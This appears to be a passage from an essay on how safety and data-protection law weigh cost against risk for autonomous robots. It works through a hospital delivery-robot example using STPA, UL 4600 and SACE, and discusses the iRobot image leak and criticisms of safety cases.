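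The ratio depends on several choices. HSE recommends discounting future costs at 3.5 per cent a year and health benefits at an effective 1.5 per cent, and doing so here leaves the ratio at about 2.5. Savings also count, so the ratio would fall to 2 if the sensor also prevented £10,000 a year of damage to doors and trolleys. Timing matters more, as the ratio would have been only 1.5 if the designers had included the sensor from the start for £200. HSE accepts that fitting a measure to old equipment may not be reasonably practicable even where the law would require it on new equipment. This does not reward a company for waiting, because the duty already applied when the equipment was new.

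The number of injuries prevented is the least certain figure. If the sensor prevented one injury a year, the ratio would be 5, and if it prevented four, the ratio would be 1.25. Nobody has years of accident records for a new kind of robot, so the company might honestly believe either. HSE wants companies to vary such assumptions and see whether the answer changes, particularly if they are using the calculation to reject a measure. It also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument. A company cannot argue that it is too poor to afford the sensor, or assume that its industry's usual practice is good enough.

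Lawyers disagree about whether the disproportion must be "gross". Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor, point out that Asquith had too little evidence about the risk and the cost to apply his own test. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), in the House of Lords, three judges preferred an older formula, under which the burden need only be disproportionate. In 2011 Lord Mance called the stricter version "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", although two dissenting judges in the same case referred to it. On the milder reading, the company with a ratio of 2.5 could leave the sensor out regardless of who was at risk. HSE still applies the stricter test, and a company that designs to the milder one can't be sure a court will accept it.

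### Offences that leave no room for cost

This kind of weighing applies to duties to reduce risk. It is no defence to an offence without that qualifier, such as speeding, even if the camera needed to prevent the offence would have cost ten times as much as the harm.

The fire safety order that has applied in England and Wales since October 2006 obliges whoever is responsible for a building to keep emergency exits, and the routes to them, clear at all times where people's safety requires it. This duty is not limited to what is reasonably practicable, so someone prosecuted under the order cannot argue that blocking an exit was cheaper. They can still plead that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, and careful engineering is evidence of that.

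European lawyers have argued about whether a duty should be absolute or qualified. The European Commission sued the United Kingdom because British law required employers to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable", a qualification absent from the European directive. HESA Newsletter's *The "reasonably practicable" clause* (2007), from a trade union research institute, complained that the clause was creating legal uncertainty. The British side replied, as HSE put it, that some other countries write the duty in absolute terms and leave the courts to apply it flexibly. The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in 2007.

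The EPSRC group wrote one version of its principle with the qualifier "as far as is practicable" and one without. The qualified version is more useful to engineers. If courts soften an absolute duty in practice, the verdicts may be the same, but engineers cannot tell from the wording beforehand which precautions a court will expect.

### Cameras in the home

European privacy law makes cost part of the duty in a different way. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "data protection by design" from any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Both while planning and for as long as it uses the data, the organisation must take appropriate measures, considering the state of the art, the cost, the purpose of using the data and the risks to people's rights. The article doesn't specify how much weight cost has, and it has no equivalent of the bias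 towards safety in *Edwards*. Its second paragraph requires the organisation, by default, to use only the data it needs for each purpose, and doesn't mention cost.

The case of iRobot's test vacuums illustrates the purpose of such a duty. In 2020 the company asked employees and paid volunteers to help gather data with a new version of its Roomba (Pringle, 2023). The robots took pictures in people's homes, and iRobot sent the pictures to Scale AI, whose contract workers label images for training AI. According to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), workers in Venezuela then shared some of them in private groups on Facebook and Discord. One showed a woman on the toilet and another a young child. iRobot said it had consent to collect the data, but participants disputed this in MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook*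 (2023).

The robots recorded the inside of homes, as their designers intended. The harm came from a chain of people that no test of a vacuum cleaner would have covered. The GDPR may not have applied to all of these homes, but Article 25's question of which known measures would have been appropriate is worth asking about all of them.

iRobot could have asked testers to approve every picture before it left the house, or kept the robots out of bathrooms. Software on the robot could also have blacked out people. The company might have objected that a vacuum cleaner has to learn to recognise people in order to avoid them. But it only has to avoid their feet, so blacking out everything above the knee would probably have cost little. A contract forbidding labellers to share pictures is much weaker, because one worker with a phone is enough to break it. Consent would not settle the matter either,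 since a tester cannot sign for every guest, and Article 25 requires protective measures even when people have agreed to the recording.

### Organising the work

A team that may have to prove it did everything practicable needs a systematic way to look for hazards. One such method is SACE, the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an iterative, eight-stage method for building a safety case, based on an analysis of the system in its environment. The team describes where the robot will work, looks for hazardous situations there, and decides how the robot can stay safe in them. It then turns those decisions into requirements and shows that the design meets them. The remaining stages cover component failures, operation outside the conditions the robot was built for, and verification.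 SACE applies to the whole robot, while York's guidance on machine learning, which the designers of the robot cloakroom adapted, applies to the learned parts of a system.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also requires a safety case and leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer. It includes long lists of topics that a safety case should address, which help engineers avoid simple oversights. It also calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that can show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true of a product in use. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its main author. The standard was written with self-driving cars in mind, but most of it makes sense for slower machines.

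Suppose an English hospital buys 12 robots to carry meals and linen to its wards. Each is 60 centimetres wide and 90 centimetres long and travels at 0.8 metres per second. A fire exit lies at the back of a recess on the main corridor.

The team first lists the laws that apply and notes how strict each one is, because that strictness determines which arguments about cost it may use later.

| Duty | Qualifier | Consequence for the robots |
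|---|---|---|
| Keep fire exits and escape routes clear | none for cost, but a defence of due diligence | no waiting near an exit, whatever the delay costs |
| Guard dangerous moving parts | practicable | a fixed cover over the lifting mechanism if one is possible |
| Protect staff and visitors from collisions | reasonably practicable | the hospital must have extra sensors fitted unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk |
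| Protect patients' data | appropriate, given cost and the state of the art | the robots keep no pictures that they don't need for navigation |

The team then restricts the operating domain. The robots use only corridors at least 2.4 metres wide, where a one-metre hospital bed can pass a robot with 80 centimetres to spare. They stay out of the emergency department and stop making deliveries when the fire alarm sounds. Each restriction removes situations that somebody would otherwise have to analyse and test.

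Next come the testable requirements. "Do not block a fire exit" is not yet one of them, because it doesn't define blocking. The team marks out a zone consisting of the recess and the two metres of corridor in front of it. No part of a robot may enter the recess. A robot may pass in front of it but may not choose to stop there, and it must leave the zone within five seconds. At normal speed this takes 3.6 seconds:

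$$\frac{2\ \text{m}+0.9\ \text{m}}{0.8\ \text{m/s}}\approx 3.6\ \text{s}.$$

If a robot breaks down in the zone, it alerts a porter, who must be able to release its brakes by hand and push it away within two minutes. The legal duty applies "at all times", so the five seconds and the two minutes are the team's guesses at what a fire inspector would tolerate. The hospital's fire officer should agree to them before anyone writes software.

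### Hazards without a broken part

HSE expects companies to assess the "full picture" rather than one hazard or location at a time. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is designed for this. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, which can be lost even when every part works. A team using STPA names the losses it wants to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command in the diagram, the team then considers four ways the command could lead to harm and works out how each might happen.

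In the hospital, one such command comes from the program that manages the fleet, which sends every robot to the nearest parking bay when the fire alarm sounds.

| How the command can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not come | the alarm system has no link to the fleet program, so the robots carry on delivering |
| It comes when it does harm | a robot sets off against a stream of people leaving the building |
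| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | the lifts shut down first, and robots on the upper floor cannot reach their bay |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | a robot gives up because people are in its way and stops in front of the exit |

The analysis also shows that the order itself can create a queue that reaches the fire exit. One bay has room for four robots, but at busy times it is the nearest bay for nine, so five queue outside. With half a metre between them, the queue is about seven metres long. Each robot is obeying a sensible order, as the robotaxis did on 15th Avenue. In a test with one robot, the bay would always be empty, so the problem would not appear. To prevent it, the fleet program can reserve places in the bay and send robots without one to stretches of wall away from any exit.

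ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise from the limits of sensors or from designers specifying the wrong behaviour, rather than from faults. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. The team changes the design to reduce the known hazards and searches for the unknown ones. A person too close for the lidar to detect properly was evidently an unknown hazard to the designers of the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian.

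The hospital robot has a similar weakness. It works out where it is by comparing laser measurements with a map of the walls. When staff park beds along both sides of the corridor, the measurements fit the map badly, and the robot's estimate of its position can be a metre out. It may then wait inside the exit zone while its estimate places it just outside. A runtime monitor that uses the same estimate, like the traffic-law monitors that rely on a car's own perception, would report no violation. The team can treat the zone as a metre longer at each end and mount a wall reflector that the laser can recognise even when beds hide everything else.

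### An exit blocked by no robot

Testing begins in simulation, where the team can sound the alarm at thousands of different moments with all 12 robots in different places. The hospital then tests real robots, because in the cloakroom experiment they spent far longer in front of the fire exit than simulated ones did. It first runs one robot with an attendant, then three robots for a month, and then the full fleet. Before each stage, the team writes down the conditions for moving on. One condition might be 1,000 passes in front of the exit without a stop, which by the $3/n$ rule makes a stop rate above 0.3 per cent unlikely.

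All of this goes well, but then a problem arises that nobody on the team has thought of. Porters bring clean linen in wheeled cages and leave each cage against the corridor wall for three minutes while they unload it. Each robot uses the corridor four times an hour. With three robots, one comes past every five minutes on average, and porters have often finished by then. With 12 robots, one comes every 75 seconds, stops behind the cage and asks the porter to move it. This happens about twice for every cage. Within two weeks, the porters are leaving their cages in the recess in front of the fire exit, the only place where no robot bothers them.

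The robots' logs show no violations, because no robot has stopped in the zone or entered the recess. But the rule that keeps them out makes the recess attractive to the porters. The porters may have used it occasionally before, but the robots have made this a habit, and the exit is now blocked for part of every morning. The month with three robots could not show this, because the porters had little reason to move. A porter might have predicted it if asked, and an STPA diagram that included the linen deliveries would have given the team a reason to ask.

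The hospital will not find out if it counts only robots in the exit zone. If the safety case includes the claim "this exit stays clear", a suitable indicator is how often anything blocks the exit, whoever put it there. A fire warden could check this on a daily walk, or the robots could report any object their lasers detect in the recess for more than a minute. The EPSRC principles left nobody responsible for finding this kind of harm, but a monitoring plan can assign the task to a named person and require the hospital to pass the findings to the manufacturer.

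Once the warden reports the cages, the hospital can have them moved that same day and cut the number of robots on the corridor to three, which restores the five-minute gaps. It can then mark a bay for the cages on the other side of the corridor and change the robots' route so that they pass it without stopping. Both measures are cheap, so the question of disproportionate cost does not arise. The hospital returns to 12 robots in steps, and if cages reappear in the recess, it takes the robots off that corridor until someone finds a better solution. The manufacturer adds the hazard to its safety case and warns its other customers, and from then on none of them can claim that the danger was unknown.

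The hospital breached its duty to keep the exit clear, and the fact that no robot was in the way is no excuse. The warden's walks and the quick repair would support a due diligence defence better than a year of flawless robot logs.

### Objections from both directions

Safety cases have many critics. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites complaints that there is too little guidance on building a sound argument, that safety cases express uncertainty badly, and that they work only where the regulatory culture supports them. The most serious criticism is confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they would find it in records like the hospital team's spotless robot logs.

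In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

A partial remedy is to give someone the job of proving the safety case wrong. For each claim, this person writes down what would refute it (for example, "something other than a robot blocks the exit") and looks for it. UL 4600's independent assessment serves a similar purpose, though an assessor paid by the manufacturer may not search thoroughly. Indicators measured in service are more reliable because they don't depend on what the assessor wants to believe. However, if the first sign of trouble is an accident, they come too late to protect the first victim.

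Another objection is that "practicable" can excuse underinvestment. A manufacturer that looks for few hazards will know of few, and it can cite its ignorance as a reason for doing nothing. The law deals with this fairly well, because the test is what experts know, not what the company has found out, and the company bears the burden of proof. The protection is weaker for "reasonably practicable", because the company usually produces the estimates. In the floor sensor example, an optimistic engineer who halved the expected number of injuries would raise the ratio from 2.5 to 5 and could then reject the sensor even for workers. An inspector may not see that calculation until somebody has been hurt. Publishing the estimates, or at least giving them to the regulator before the robots go into service, would make it harder to rely on optimistic ones.

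Elliott and Appleby have the opposite worry, that the "gross disproportion" test forces companies to spend irrationally. They think this is worst in public services. Parliament sets the budget of the National Health Service, and in their view health and safety law cannot reasonably require spending that conflicts with it. A hospital that spends £400,000 on floor sensors to prevent £160,000 worth of injuries has less money for treating patients, and some of those patients may come to more harm than the sensors prevent. But if a hospital's budget determined how safe its robots had to be, porters in poor hospitals would have less protection than porters in rich ones. The Court of Appeal rejected a budget-based standard for private companies, and HSE likewise refuses to consider what a particular employer can afford. It seems better to keep one standard of safety and let a hospital that cannot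 meet it do without the robots.

Doing without robots or restricting where they may go also has drawbacks. If the hospital keeps them off the wards at night, nurses have to fetch things themselves. Twenty trips of 12 minutes take up four hours of nursing time every night, during which patients may fall or wait for pain relief. HSE's guidance calls this a transfer of risk. If a precaution creates a different danger, the company has to control that danger too, and it should drop the precaution if the new risk would still be greater than the one it prevents. The team therefore has to weigh the risk of falls against the risk of blocked exits when deciding whether to restrict the robots.

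A narrow domain is still the sensible place to start, because mistakes do less harm with three robots on one corridor than with 12 throughout the building. But it could become permanent because nobody has a reason to collect the evidence for widening it. Each restriction should therefore come with the condition for lifting it, such as eight weeks in which the warden finds the exit clear on every walk.
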